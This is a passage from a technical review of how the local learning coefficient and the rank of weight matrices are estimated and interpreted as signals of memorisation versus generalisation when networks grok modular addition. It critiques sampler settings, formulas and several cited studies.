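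The definition of the LLC restricts the weights to a small ball around $w^*$. The pull $\gamma$ replaces the ball, and in exactly flat directions it is the only thing that stops the weights from drifting away. But it also affects the answer, as one can see by working out the estimate for a bowl-shaped minimum with curvatures $h_i$. An ideal sampler spreads along direction $i$ with variance $1/(n\beta h_i+\gamma)$, which raises the mean loss by half of $h_i$ times that variance. Adding up the directions and multiplying by $n\beta$ gives

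$$\hat\lambda=\frac{1}{2}\sum_i\frac{h_i}{h_i+\gamma/(n\beta)}.$$

This is half of the soft count $N(H,a)$ with threshold $a=\gamma/(n\beta)$. The exact LLC has no threshold, but the estimator brings one back.

For the minimum with curvatures 100, 1 and 0.01, whose true LLC is 1.5, the formula gives these values at $n\beta=1{,}000$:

| Pull $\gamma$ | Threshold $\gamma/(n\beta)$ | Estimate $\hat\lambda$ |
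|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 1.45 |
| 10 | 0.01 | 1.24 |
| 100 | 0.1 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 0.75 |
| 10,000 | 10 | 0.50 |
| 100,000 | 100 | 0.26 |

Each tenfold increase in $\gamma$ lowers the estimate by 0.21 to 0.25, so it falls almost linearly with $\log\gamma$. This happens because the curvatures are evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale, and increasing $\gamma$ suppresses their contributions to the estimate one after another.

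Cullen and colleagues found that LLC estimates depend log-linearly on $\gamma$ in a real network. When they re-estimated the LLC of a single trained model, changing only the sampler's $\gamma$ and step size, the estimates varied by orders of magnitude. They explain this by the volume of weights the sampler can reach, which grows exponentially as $\gamma$ decreases. The bowl formula suggests another possible cause of such large differences. Once the threshold exceeds every curvature, the estimate is approximately $n\beta\,\mathrm{tr}(H)/(2\gamma)$, which is inversely proportional to $\gamma$.

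In that regime, the estimator really measures the trace of the Hessian, so Dinh and colleagues' objection applies again, and rescaling the weights can change the estimate. Furman and Lau (2024), in *Estimating the Local Learning Coefficient at Scale*, tested this by rescaling adjacent layers of small ReLU networks by factors spanning eight orders of magnitude. The estimate stayed constant, but they had adjusted each layer's step size by hand to compensate for the known rescaling. In a trained network, nobody knows the right adjustment in advance, so the sampler has to learn it.

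Raising $n\beta$ also keeps the samples near $w^*$ and lowers the threshold. Cullen and colleagues recommend trying this before adding a pull towards $w^*$, although their own experiments used $n\beta=30$ and $\gamma=5$, which puts the threshold at about 0.17. With about 1,120 training pairs, the usual $\beta$ would have given $n\beta\approx160$. If $n\beta$ is too low, the sampler may leave the basin, but if it is too high, the weights hardly move and the estimate becomes noisy.

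### Step size, chain length and calibration

The step size has to suit steep and flat directions at once. In the three-curvature example with $n\beta=1{,}000$ and $\gamma=1$, the direction with curvature 100 makes the sampler diverge if $\eta$ is 0.00004 or more. At $\eta=0.00001$ the sampler is stable, but that direction still contributes a third too much to the estimate. The same step size is too small for the direction with curvature 0.01, where the variance takes about 9,000 steps to reach 63% of its final value and has reached only 7% after 700 steps.

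A step size that is too large makes the estimate too high or yields no estimate. A step size that is too small, or a chain that is too short, makes the estimate too low, because every chain starts at $w^*$, where the excess loss is zero. Burn-in discards the samples taken while the loss is still climbing.

Studies use chains of very different lengths. Cullen and colleagues describe 100 to 500 burn-in steps, 200 to 1,000 further samples and 4 to 8 chains as typical. They used 100 burn-in steps, 600 further samples and 3 chains, with a step size of 0.0001. Hitchcock and Hoogland (2025), in *From Global to Local*, ran a single chain of 50,000 steps and discarded the first 45,000.

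Users calibrate these settings by running the estimator over a grid of step sizes and values of $\gamma$ or $n\beta$. They check that the sampled loss levels off in each chain, then look for a plateau, a region of the grid where $\hat\lambda$ barely changes. This catches many errors, but a plateau may not exist. The table above shows none over five orders of magnitude of $\gamma$. The estimate on a plateau can also be wrong. In the three-curvature example, no stable step size lets the flattest direction reach even a third of its final variance within 700 steps, so an estimate that looks settled could still be missing most of that direction's contribution.

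### Tests against known answers

Checking the estimates requires networks whose LLC is known. The most realistic such networks are deep linear networks, which multiply their input by several weight matrices in turn with no nonlinearity in between. They can compute only linear functions, but their loss landscapes are singular for the same reason as that of the two-weight network with output $xy$. In 2024, Miki Aoyagi published an exact formula for the lowest LLC among the perfect solutions of a deep linear network.

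Furman and Lau generated random deep linear networks with up to 100 million parameters and compared the SGLD estimates with Aoyagi's formula. The estimates agreed closely with the theoretical values at every size, both at a known minimum and at one found by ordinary training. However, the formula gives only a lower bound for the particular solution they measured, which weakens this test. They also tested a ReLU network with two hidden layers of 20 units, for which no exact value is available. On datasets of 100 to 100,000 examples, SGLD agreed with a slower sampler that uses the full gradient and corrects for step-size errors.

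Hitchcock and Hoogland removed this weakness by constructing solutions whose own LLC they could calculate. They calculated it for the most degenerate solutions, which have the lowest LLC, in networks with about 100,000 to 100 million parameters. For less degenerate solutions, the calculation takes so much computation that they had to stop at about 10,000 parameters. They compared five samplers over a range of step sizes, using the relative error $(\lambda-\hat\lambda)/\lambda$.

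In their main example, with about 10 million parameters, every sampler had a mean relative error near zero at some step size, but a significant fraction of plain SGLD runs diverged at those step sizes. Two variants of SGLD, one based on the optimiser RMSProp and the other on Adam, scale each weight's step size using its recent gradients. They were accurate over a wider range of step sizes and varied less between networks. Their advantage was less clear at 100,000 parameters, which is closer to the size of networks that grok. Cullen and colleagues' main network, for example, has about 163,000 weights.

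Another advantage of RMSProp-SGLD is that its failures are easy to see. When the step size is too large, the sampled loss spikes and the estimates rise orders of magnitude above $d/2$, the largest value the theory allows. The Adam variant degrades gradually, without a clear sign in its loss. Hitchcock and Hoogland also tried plain SGLD and RMSProp-SGLD on a small language model. RMSProp-SGLD gave consistent curves over training and returned invalid numbers when the step size was too large, whereas plain SGLD could return plausible but inaccurate values. The model's true LLC is unknown, so the evidence for inaccuracy is that the results were inconsistent across step sizes.

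The errors also depended on the kind of solution. In networks of up to about 10,000 parameters, plain SGLD was accurate at the less degenerate solutions but too low at the most degenerate ones, and larger steps mostly led to more numerical failures. The RMSProp and Adam variants were systematically too high at the less degenerate solutions. Each bias would exaggerate the difference between a high-LLC network and a low-LLC one. If memorising and generalising solutions differ in degeneracy, as the basin account of grokking assumes, the estimated gap between them may be too large even if its direction is right.

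It is uncertain how far these tests carry over to ordinary networks. In a deep linear network, $2\lambda$ equals the number of directions that lead away from the set of perfect solutions. Hitchcock and Hoogland point out that in general this number is only an upper bound on $2\lambda$. The loss $x^4$, for instance, has one such direction but $2\lambda=1/2$, and deep linear networks have no minima of this kind.

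There is also no proof that SGLD samples correctly in such landscapes. The existing proofs assume a limit on how fast the gradient grows with distance. In a deep linear network with $N$ layers, the loss is a polynomial of degree $2N$, so its gradient exceeds that limit when $N > 1$. Hitchcock and Hoogland regard explaining the sampler's success near a minimum as an open theoretical problem.

### Checkpoints that are not minima

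The derivation assumes that $w^*$ is a local minimum, but researchers who study grokking estimate the LLC at checkpoints throughout training, and most checkpoints aren't minima. If there are lower losses nearby, the sampler finds them, and the mean sampled loss exceeds $L(w^*)$ by less than it should. With a weak pull and a long chain,

$$\hat\lambda\approx\lambda-n\beta\,\big(L(w^*)-L_{\min}\big),$$

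where $L_{\min}$ is the lowest loss in the basin. The estimate is negative if the gap is large enough, which at least makes the problem obvious.

Smaller gaps are harder to notice. Suppose that in the worked case the loss of 0.100 at $w^*$ is 0.010 above the bottom of the basin. The estimate is still 54, but the true $\lambda$ is about 65. If further training takes the network to the bottom, the estimate rises to 65 even though the basin has not changed. At $n\beta=30$, the same gap would shift the estimate by only 0.3, so a lower $n\beta$ reduces this error but makes the measurement less local.

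A change in the training loss can also move the estimate the other way. Cross-entropy loss has less curvature at larger margins, so a direction that controls the margin counts for less as a classifier becomes more confident. With two classes and a threshold of 0.001, it counts as 0.99 at a margin of 2 but only about 0.25 at a margin of 8. The estimate can therefore fall as the network becomes more confident, even if none of its answers change.

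Training for longer doesn't always solve the problem. With weight decay, the weights settle where its pull balances the gradient of the loss, which is generally not a minimum of the loss alone. If a network classifies all its training examples correctly, scaling up its outputs always lowers the cross-entropy further, so the training loss has no minimum nearby. Cullen and colleagues avoid the problem with cross-entropy by using squared error, and they recommend including a weak weight decay term in the sampler to match the one used in training. Researchers working on modular addition have also tried refining the estimator for checkpoints that aren't at a minimum of the training loss.

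Furman and Lau measured a modified version of $\hat\lambda$ while a deep linear network trained. The estimate rose with each drop in the training loss. This rise has a known cause, because deep linear networks learn maps of increasing rank, and a higher rank needs more parameters. In a network whose mechanism is unknown, the same curve could mean either that its structure became more complex or that the network moved closer to the bottom of the same basin.

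### Which comparisons are safe

Comparisons are safest between networks with the same architecture and similar training loss, using the same sampler, $\gamma$, $n\beta$, step size and chain length. Lau and colleagues compared image classifiers in roughly this way. They had no true values to calibrate against, so they changed one training setting at a time. Higher learning rates, smaller batches and more momentum were each associated with a lower $\hat\lambda$ and higher test accuracy, although training loss had reached zero in most runs.

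The benchmark supports trusting the order of the estimates more than their values. Hitchcock and Hoogland counted how often a sampler ranked two networks correctly. The RMSProp and Adam variants ranked networks well even at step sizes too small to give accurate values.

Even the order of two estimates can depend on $\gamma$. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one basin has two directions of curvature 10 and another has five of curvature 0.01. Their true LLCs are 1 and 2.5. At $n\beta=1{,}000$ and $\gamma=1$, the bowl formula gives 1.0 and 2.3, which is the right order. At $\gamma=1{,}000$, it gives 0.91 and 0.02, which is the wrong order. An ordering is therefore much more convincing if it holds over a wide range of $\gamma$ and the difference is larger than the variation between chains.

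Comparing networks trained on different numbers of examples requires care, because setting $\beta=1/\log n$ makes $n\beta$, and therefore the threshold, depend on $n$. Keeping $n\beta$ fixed avoids this.

Absolute values of the estimates are not safe to interpret, since a different $\gamma$ could give a very different number for the same weights. For example, we can't conclude from an estimate of 54 that a network uses 109 dimensions. Cullen and colleagues therefore test only whether $\hat\lambda$ grows in proportion to the width of the network and to $p$ when they compare their estimates with exact formulas.

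## The learning coefficient of networks that memorise and networks that generalise

A single estimate of $\hat\lambda$ depends heavily on the sampler's settings, so the most informative experiments measure how $\hat\lambda$ changes as the task grows. A lookup table for modular addition has on the order of $p^2$ entries, whereas the circular rule needs only a few numbers for each of the $p$ inputs and $p$ outputs. If the LLC reflects how much a network has stored, it should grow with $p^2$ in networks that memorise and with $p$ in networks that have learned the rule.

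### Growth with the size of the table

Researchers at a hackathon in Melbourne tested this in October 2023. They trained one-layer networks on 80% of the addition table for a range of primes $p$ up to 53, then estimated the LLC of each finished network, averaging five runs per prime. For a given architecture, the estimates were very nearly linear in $p$, at about $8p$.

The theoretical minimum for this architecture is an effective dimension of $4p$, probably because a circle of one frequency needs a cosine and a sine for each of the $p$ inputs and each of the $p$ outputs. The experimenters suggest that the observed slope is twice as steep because a network reaches a low loss only when at least two frequencies work together. All their networks had learned at least four. But an effective dimension of $4p$ corresponds to $\lambda=2p$, so if the plotted numbers are $\hat\lambda$ itself, the estimate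 is four times the theoretical value, and the slope is weaker evidence than the straightness of the line.

For comparison, they trained the same architecture on a random operation, a table of arbitrary answers in which $(a,b)$ and $(b,a)$ have the same answer. A network can only memorise such a table. Here $\hat\lambda$ grew roughly as the number of training pairs, $0.8p^2$, plus a constant. This fits the idea, which Kaarel and Dmitry describe as folklore in *Grokking, memorization, and generalization*, that each memorised example adds about one effective dimension.

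The fit was best for $p$ between 5 and 25. A network needs on the order of $p^2$ parameters to memorise a table, but the number of parameters in these networks grew only in proportion to $p$, so they fitted the larger tables poorly. The memorising networks still had the higher estimates up to $p=40$, but their growth was no longer clearly quadratic. The reliable estimates for the two tasks overlap only around $p=23$, where the formulas give 184 for addition and 423 for the random operation.

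The close agreement with the number of training pairs may be partly luck. Because the order of $a$ and $b$ didn't matter, 500 randomly chosen training pairs at $p=25$ would contain only about 308 different facts. But the number of different facts also grows as $p^2$, so the contrast between linear and quadratic growth still holds.

Taken literally, the two formulas give the lookup table the lower LLC when $p$ is below 10. The same happens at larger $p$ if the training set is small enough. At $p=53$, the rule has an LLC of about 424, and a lookup table covering less than 15% of the pairs would have a lower one. A low LLC means that a solution is compact, which can be true of a small lookup table as well as a general rule.

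### Several frequencies at once

At $p=53$ the addition networks each learned between four and seven frequencies, yet their estimated learning coefficients stayed within about 10% of each other. If each frequency needed its own directions in weight space, a network with seven should have a much higher estimate than one with four. Counting Hessian eigenvalues would give a number proportional to the number of frequencies if a direction counts when moving the weights along it damages one frequency, and zero if it counts only when this damages all of them.

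The experimenters attribute the result to crossing valleys in the loss landscape. If the loss stays low as long as one of two frequencies is intact, it behaves like $x^2y^2$, which has the same LLC as $x^2$ alone. If the network instead needs any two of its frequencies, the LLC equals that of two frequencies, however many the network has learned. This would also explain the slope of $8p$.

The experimenters acknowledge that real networks are more complicated, because several frequencies together reach a much lower loss than this picture suggests. They expect the LLC to be independent of the number of frequencies only when regularisation is moderate. When it is strong, each frequency has small weights, and they expect the LLC to grow with the number of frequencies.

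### Following the estimate through training

These results are for networks that had finished training. At the hackathon, the researchers also estimated the LLC at checkpoints during training, where the weights are not at a minimum. An ordinary sampler would quickly move to weights with a lower loss. To prevent this, they computed the gradient at the checkpoint and let the sampler move only at right angles to it. The loss has no slope at the checkpoint in these remaining directions, but the checkpoint can still be a saddle, with lower losses a short distance away.

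They reported that the estimates correlated closely with test loss, although they computed them from training data alone. One reader objected that the plot didn't show this clearly. Test loss rose over the first five checkpoints and then fell sharply, but it was hard to find a matching point on the curve for $\hat\lambda$. The estimate did begin to climb more steeply, but the falling training loss could explain that.

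The objection is convincing, because an estimate made above the bottom of a basin is too low and rises as the network approaches the bottom. Restricting the sampler reduces this bias but doesn't remove it. The estimate also rose as the networks generalised, whereas it should fall if grokking is a move to a simpler basin.

These runs were probably not cases of grokking in the usual sense either. Kaarel and Dmitry discuss networks from the same line of experiments. Dmitry uses "grokking" for any sudden improvement in generalisation, whether or not the network has already fitted its training data. In most of the architectures, this improvement came long before training accuracy passed 50%, so there was no plateau where a memorising and a generalising network could be compared at the same training loss.

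### Formulas for quadratic networks

Cullen and colleagues study networks that do grok and are simple enough for exact LLC formulas. Their network receives $a$ and $b$ as a vector of length $2p$ containing two ones. Each of its $K$ hidden units squares a weighted sum of this vector, and each of the $p$ outputs is a weighted sum of the hidden units. They train it with squared error, after subtracting from each output's errors their average over the training examples.

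For a network that has found an exact solution, the argument goes as follows.

1. Since the hidden units square their inputs, every output is a quadratic function of the input. A symmetric matrix $Q_k$ describes output $k$. If $w_j$ is the vector of input weights of hidden unit $j$ and $v_{kj}$ is its weight to output $k$, then $Q_k=\sum_j v_{kj}\,w_jw_j^{\mathsf T}$.
2. A change in the weights affects the function only if it changes at least one of these $p$ matrices. The LLC is therefore half the number of independent ways in which small changes in the weights can change the matrices.
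3. A hidden unit has $2p$ input weights and $p$ output weights. Multiplying the former by $\alpha$ and dividing the latter by $\alpha^2$ changes nothing, so one direction drops out and $3p-1$ remain.
4. If the hidden units don't duplicate each other's effects, their directions add up and $\lambda=\tfrac12K(3p-1)$. The formula holds until the count reaches the total number of free entries in the matrices.

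Cullen and colleagues use this as their prediction for the generalising solution late in training. For the memorising solution, they follow the staged account of training in *Provable Scaling Laws of Feature Emergence from Learning Dynamics of Grokking* (2025). In the first stage, the output weights quickly fit the labels while the hidden units stay close to their random initial weights. With the hidden units frozen, the network is linear in its $pK$ output weights, and the LLC is half the number of output-weight directions that affect the predictions:

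$$\lambda=\tfrac12\,p\,\min(\ell,K),$$

where $\ell$ is the number of linearly independent features that random hidden units can produce on the data. They don't calculate $\ell$ exactly for modular addition, but they derive bounds that place $\lambda$ between $\tfrac12p(2p-1)$ and $\tfrac12pK$.

### Testing the formulas against the claim

The account of grokking as basin selection requires the memorising solution to have the higher LLC. Cullen and colleagues don't compare the formulas at the size of their main experiment, which used $p=53$ and $K=1{,}024$. Inserting these numbers gives:

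| Solution | Formula | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Memorising, lower bound | $\tfrac12p(2p-1)$ | 2,783 |
| Memorising, upper bound | $\tfrac12pK$ | 27,136 |
| Generalising, all units distinct | $\tfrac12K(3p-1)$ | 80,896 |

This is the wrong order. Even the upper bound for memorising is only a third of the value for generalising.

The paper calls the late-stage value a generic reference and notes that if only $K_{\text{eff}}$ hidden units are distinct, $K_{\text{eff}}$ replaces $K$ in the formula. Each distinct unit then contributes 79. Given the lower bound for memorising, the claimed order is guaranteed only if the generalising network uses at most 35 distinct units. An exact solution needs at least 52, because the centred answers vary in 52 independent directions across the outputs and each hidden unit can supply only one.

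The lower bound is looser than necessary, however. For an input pair $(a,b)$, a hidden unit computes $(s_a+t_b)^2$, where $s_a$ and $t_b$ are its weights for the two numbers. The square contains the product $2s_at_b$, which is different for every pair, so $\ell$ is the number of pairs in the data. The training set alone has about 1,120 pairs, more than the 1,024 hidden units. The memorising formula therefore gives exactly 27,136, and the claimed order holds if the generalising network uses at most 343 distinct units. This seems possible, but checking it requires counting the distinct units in trained networks.

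The memorising formula varies only the output weights, whereas the SGLD sampler perturbs all the network's weights. The formula holds the hidden layer fixed, which contains two thirds of the weights, so it may understate the LLC of the memorising network.

The value of 80,896 is also too high for this task. The whole addition table has $53^3=148{,}877$ outputs. If the LLC is half the number of independent ways to change those outputs, as the derivation assumes, it cannot exceed 74,439. The estimator uses only the training pairs, which lowers the limit to about 29,800. The formula overshoots because it assumes that the inputs reveal every entry of the matrices $Q_k$, but inputs with only two ones cannot do this.

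Replacing $K$ with $K_{\text{eff}}$ may underestimate the LLC. Unused units can add to the LLC because a hidden unit whose weights are all zero still affects the loss if its input and output weights grow together. The formulas therefore don't determine which solution has the higher LLC, so it must be measured.

### The rise and fall of the estimate during grokking

In their main experiment, Cullen and colleagues trained the network with $p=53$ and $K=1{,}024$ from 100 random initialisations, using 40% of the table, weak weight decay and a learning rate of 0.0001. Training loss fell sharply early on and training accuracy reached its maximum almost at once, while validation accuracy (accuracy on the unseen pairs) stayed low for a long time. The average $\hat\lambda$ rose to a peak, then fell as validation accuracy rose sharply. They found similar curves for other values of $p$, widths, learning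 rates and weight decays.

The fall in $\hat\lambda$ is the important part. A rise could again mean only that the network was approaching the bottom of its basin, but this can't explain a fall while training accuracy is constant.

They also tracked the trace of the Hessian. To estimate it without computing the whole matrix, they drew random vectors $v$ with independent entries of variance 1 and averaged $v^{\mathsf T}Hv$ over 100 of them. The trace closely followed $\hat\lambda$ up to the end of grokking, and both peaked before validation accuracy rose. Once accuracy had saturated, $\hat\lambda$ continued to fall towards a plateau, while the trace began to rise.

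Cullen and colleagues interpret this as continued simplification, in which weight decay removes more unneeded directions while the remaining ones become steeper. They conclude that curvature alone is not a complete measure of complexity. This is true of the trace, but the whole pattern may have a simpler explanation in the sampler's settings. At a bowl-shaped minimum, those settings make $\hat\lambda$ half of a soft count of the directions with curvature above about 0.17. If most directions are much flatter than that, $\hat\lambda$ is about three times the trace, so the two must move together. A steep direction adds at most 1/2 to $\hat\lambda$ but adds its full curvature to the trace.

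As an invented example, suppose a network has 100 directions of curvature 0.01 at the end of grokking, so the trace is 1 and the estimate $\hat\lambda$ is 2.8. If further training leaves two directions of curvature 1, the trace doubles to 2 and $\hat\lambda$ falls to 0.86. Counting the directions with curvature above the right threshold would therefore show the same separation. Computing that count on the same checkpoints would show whether $\hat\lambda$ adds any information to it.

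### Learning rate and the severity of grokking

Cullen and colleagues also looked for a link between the LLC and the length of the delay. They measured the severity of grokking as the gap between training and validation accuracy, averaged over the whole run. If a network has perfect training accuracy throughout and its validation accuracy is 20% for the first half of training and 100% for the second, its severity is 0.4. Runs that end below 95% validation accuracy get a score of zero, so the measure can't distinguish a network that never generalises from one that generalises immediately.

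Larger learning rates were associated with less severe grokking and a lower peak in $\hat\lambda$. The paper suggests that large steps keep the network away from sharp regions with a high LLC, but stresses that this is an interpretation, not something singular learning theory implies. The learning rate might also affect the delay before generalisation and the peak separately.

*Provable Scaling Laws of Feature Emergence from Learning Dynamics of Grokking* reports that a higher learning rate can instead hinder generalisation when training data are scarce. With $p=127$ and 20% of the table as training data, networks trained at learning rates of 0.001 and 0.002 found solutions built from waves, while those trained at 0.005 found solutions that did not generalise. According to its theory, only generalising optima exist when there is enough data, only memorising optima exist when there is very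 little, and the two may coexist in between. An LLC can rank two basins only if both exist, so the picture of competing basins may apply only to this middle range.

### Wider networks

The two sets of experiments gave conflicting results about width. Cullen and colleagues found that the final $\hat\lambda$ grew in proportion to the number of hidden units, although networks of every width eventually generalised. They infer that a wide network is not just a narrow one with redundant units added. At the hackathon, larger networks had only slightly higher estimates, even though the largest was more than three times the size of the smallest.

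There are several possible reasons. Kaarel and Dmitry mention that most of the networks in their line of experiments represented each number as a short vector, which limited how many frequencies could fit, regardless of the number of hidden units. The quadratic network has no such bottleneck, so extra width gives it room for more distinct units. The training sets also differed, covering 80% of the table at the hackathon and 40% in the later work.

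The estimator could also be the cause. When most curvatures lie below the threshold, $\hat\lambda$ follows the trace, which can grow with width because there are more weights to perturb. Re-estimating the same trained networks over a wide range of $\gamma$ would help separate this effect from a real increase in dimension.

The disagreement matters because effective dimension is meant to exclude capacity that the task doesn't need. If $\hat\lambda$ is proportional to width in networks that all compute modular addition correctly, it still includes some of that capacity, and a wide generalising network could score higher than a narrow memorising one.

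### Free energy and the time to grok

If basin selection explains grokking, the difference in free energy between the memorising and generalising solutions might also predict how long the transition takes. Lakkapragada (2025), in *Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions*, tested the hypothesis that the time between memorisation and generalisation depends exponentially on the change in free energy. The hypothesis was made by analogy with the Arrhenius law in chemistry, which relates the speed of a reaction to its activation energy.

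Lakkapragada trained 500 networks with the hackathon's architecture on 40% of the table at $p=53$. Only 168 grokked. For these, a plot of the log of the waiting time against the change in free energy sloped downward, but the fit was poor. Lakkapragada considers the result consistent with the hypothesis. This is hard to accept because of the signs. The formula as written predicts an upward slope when the effective inverse temperature is positive. The paper also defines the free-energy change as the earlier value minus the later one, but requires it to be negative.

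The analogy also has a deeper problem. The speed of a chemical reaction depends on the height of the barrier between the two states, not on the difference between their energies. The free energies of two basins can show which one a Bayesian learner prefers, but not how long training takes to get from one to the other. Lakkapragada leaves estimating the barrier to future work. A second test, on 60 very small networks that pass through several transitions, gave an upward slope with one method of detecting transitions and a downward slope with another, and Lakkapragada calls it inconclusive.

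The same paper contains useful checks of the estimator. For linear networks that multiply a 100-dimensional input by a matrix of rank $r$, theory predicts $\lambda=\tfrac12r(200-r)$, and the estimates followed this curve but were about 13% too low. For polynomials fitted to data between −1 and 1, the estimates fell well below half the number of coefficients, and narrower input ranges lowered them further. A likely cause is that high powers of small numbers are tiny. At $x=0.5$, for example, $x^{100}$ is about $10^{-30}$, so changing its coefficient hardly affects the loss and the sampler misses it. Lakkapragada suggests instead that different coefficients can give the same function on a limited range, but two polynomials that agree on a whole interval have the same coefficients.

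Lakkapragada reports in a footnote that, on a task of fitting sine waves, a wide ReLU network that memorised had a lower LLC than a linear model that was built from waves and generalised. Because the two models had different architectures, this isn't a fair test of whether the LLC detects memorisation. But it shows that comparing LLCs across architectures can give the wrong answer in practice, as it did in Lau and colleagues' artificial example.

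### The learning coefficient on the four tests

There is good but incomplete evidence that the LLC differs between memorising and generalising networks at matched loss. The hackathon comparison kept the architecture fixed but changed the labels, and the sizes barely overlapped. The fall in the LLC within Cullen and colleagues' runs is stronger evidence, since the network and the training data stay the same. Training accuracy is constant during the fall, but training loss may not be.

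In the quadratic networks, the LLC peaks before validation accuracy rises, and this pattern persists under learning rates and weight decays that change how long grokking takes. Comparing the step at which $\hat\lambda$ peaks with the grokking onset in individual runs would be more convincing than averaged curves. The hackathon's training curves add little evidence about timing, because training loss was still changing.

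The LLC also needs only training data, both for the estimate and for calibrating the sampler.

The main gap is the lack of negative controls. Networks trained on the random operation have high estimates once they have memorised it, but this does not show that $\hat\lambda$ stays high if they continue to train. Weight decay might shrink the weights, flatten the loss and lower $\hat\lambda$ in a network that never generalises. Lakkapragada had 332 networks that did not grok but estimated the LLC only for those that did. The missing experiment would take little compute. It would train the quadratic network on a random table with the same weight decay and check whether $\hat\lambda$ still peaks and falls.

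## Rank of the weight matrices

The rank of a weight matrix is easier to measure than the LLC, because one can calculate it from the matrix alone. Estimating the LLC requires sampling many nearby weight settings, and the result depends on the sampler. The evidence on rank is also better, since Mehendale and Chopra tracked it in networks that memorised and never generalised as well as in networks that grokked.

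### Effective rank and stable rank

A weight matrix $W$ turns one vector into another. Its singular value decomposition breaks this into separate steps,

$$W=\sum_i \sigma_i\,u_i v_i^{\mathsf T},$$

where each step takes the part of the input along direction $v_i$, multiplies it by the singular value $\sigma_i\geq 0$ and outputs the result along direction $u_i$. The $v_i$ are perpendicular to one another, and so are the $u_i$. The ordinary rank is the number of nonzero singular values. In a trained network few singular values are exactly zero, so the ordinary rank is usually as high as it can be, and researchers use softer counts.

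Effective rank is the exponential of the entropy of the normalised singular values:

$$\mathrm{ER}(W)=\exp\Big(-\sum_i p_i\log p_i\Big),\qquad p_i=\frac{\sigma_i}{\sum_j\sigma_j}.$$

If $k$ singular values are equal and the rest are zero, the effective rank is $k$. Stable rank is the sum of the squared singular values divided by the square of the largest, $\sum_i\sigma_i^2/\sigma_1^2$, so it depends much more on the largest singular value than effective rank does.

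A matrix with singular values 4, 2, 1 and 1 has an effective rank of about 3.36. The values' shares of their total are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8, the entropy of these shares is 1.21, and $e^{1.21}\approx 3.36$. The stable rank is 22/16, or about 1.4. If the largest singular value grows from 4 to 8, the effective rank falls to 2.67 and the stable rank to 1.1, even though the other three have not changed. A fall in effective rank can therefore mean that small singular values have shrunk or that large ones have grown.

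Multiplying the whole matrix by a constant, as when the weights shrink uniformly, changes neither measure, but rescaling individual hidden units does. Suppose two ReLU units have incoming weights that form the identity matrix, whose effective rank is 2. Multiplying one unit's incoming weights by 10 and dividing its outgoing weights by 10 leaves the function unchanged but lowers the effective rank to 1.36. Dinh and colleagues' objection to curvature measures therefore also applies to these measures, in a weaker form.

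### Early evidence, and why weight decay lowers rank

Researchers first noticed that networks become sparser during grokking when they counted hidden units. In *A Tale of Two Circuits*, Merrill, Tsilivis and Shukla (2023) trained networks with 1,000 hidden units on sparse parity. The input is a list of 40 numbers, each 1 or −1, and the answer is the product of three of them. The network has to learn from examples which three matter. They removed the hidden units with the smallest incoming weights until a prediction changed, then counted the units that remained. The count fell by orders of magnitude as the network generalised and ended at six or eight units in each of five runs. They also constructed networks with six and eight units that solve the task exactly, and speculate that training finds a variant of these. A four-unit solution exists, but training never found it.

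"A Tale of Two Circuits" describes grokking as competition between a dense subnetwork, which dominates first and generalises poorly, and a sparse one that replaces it. The units of the sparse subnetwork had weights of ordinary size until shortly before the transition. Their weights then grew rapidly while those of most other units decayed.

In *Approaching Deep Learning through the Spectral Dynamics of Weights*, Yunis, Patel and colleagues (2024) trained one-layer transformers on modular addition and tracked the singular values of the weight matrices. When they trained on 30% of the addition table with strong weight decay, validation loss dropped just as all the weight matrices became low-rank. With the same data and no weight decay, neither happened. With 90% of the table and no weight decay, the network generalised and had low rank from early in training, although many of its singular values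 were above 1. So low rank requires neither weight decay nor small weights. In separate experiments, networks trained on random labels ended with much higher rank than those trained on true labels.

Their values are not comparable with those in later work, because they divide the entropy by the ordinary rank instead of taking its exponential. The result shows a trend, but it cannot be read as a number of directions. For example, singular values of 4, 2, 1 and 1 give 0.30, and the maximum for four directions is 0.35.

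A simple case shows why weight decay would lower rank. Suppose two consecutive layers $A$ and $B$ have no nonlinearity between them, so that only the product $AB$ matters. The sum of the squared weights in $A$ and $B$ is at least twice the nuclear norm of $AB$, which is the sum of its singular values. Weight decay therefore pushes this sum down. It pushes equally hard on large and small singular values, so the small ones tend to reach zero first, which lowers the rank.

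Weight decay can also produce generalisation directly. *The Geometry of Grokking* (Musat, 2025) proves that after a network has memorised its data, training with squared error and very weak weight decay shrinks the weights as directly as possible while keeping the loss near zero. In the paper's simplest example, a network outputs $w_1x_1+w_2x_2$ and is trained only on 1 + 1 = 2. Starting from −1 and 1, the weights quickly reach about 0 and 2, which fits the example. Weight decay then moves them slowly to about 1 and 1, which is ordinary addition. Weight decay could therefore cause both generalisation and low rank.

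### When the rank falls

The timing of changes in rank gives a first indication of how rank and generalisation are related. Mehendale and Chopra describe a study by Lei and Xu (2026) that presents grokking as construction followed by compression, tracked through the network's Jacobian (a matrix of derivatives of its outputs). Mehendale and Chopra measured the rank of the weights at frequent checkpoints and also found construction followed by compression.

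The experiments used one-layer transformers trained on 30% of the addition table modulo 97, with strong weight decay. The runs that grokked all memorised their training data almost at once, but they began to grok at very different times. The main measurements are of $W_{\text{in}}$, the matrix that feeds the transformer's 512 hidden units.

The effective rank of this matrix falls twice. The first fall comes from weight decay, not grokking. Weight decay multiplies the weights by 0.999 at every step, so by step 4,000 the initial random values have shrunk to 2% of their original size. Random weights spread over all directions, so losing them lowers the effective rank to about 60% of its starting value. Anyone who looked only at the total decrease would count this as compression, so Mehendale and Chopra measure from step 4,000.

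The second fall is steepest about 900 steps after the onset on average (standard deviation about 500), whether the network groks early or late. It begins roughly 1,900 steps before the onset, when test accuracy has typically already started to rise, and 63% of it happens after the onset. This measure was defined on 14 successful runs, and the test was then repeated on 15 new ones, where the average lag was 850 steps.

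From step 4,000 to the end of training, effective rank fell by about 60% in the 29 runs that grokked and by 15–23% in the seven that did not. Weaker weight decay could explain the smaller fall in six of these seven, but the seventh had the same weight decay as the runs that grokked, and its effective rank fell least, by 15%.

A better comparison is among the 29 successful runs. At step 10,000, 12 had reached their onset and 17 had not. Mehendale and Chopra counted how many singular directions of $W_{\text{in}}$ account for 99% of the sum of squared singular values. The average was 43 in the runs past their onset and 77 in the others, while the run that never grokked had 84. Weight decay and training time cannot explain the gap between 43 and 77, because both were the same in all 29 runs.

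A weight matrix in a transformer can have low rank without that being informative. The query matrix, which helps determine which positions the network attends to, had rank 4 in every run, including the seven that failed. The network gives its answer at a position that always holds the equals sign, so each of the four attention heads needs only one query vector.

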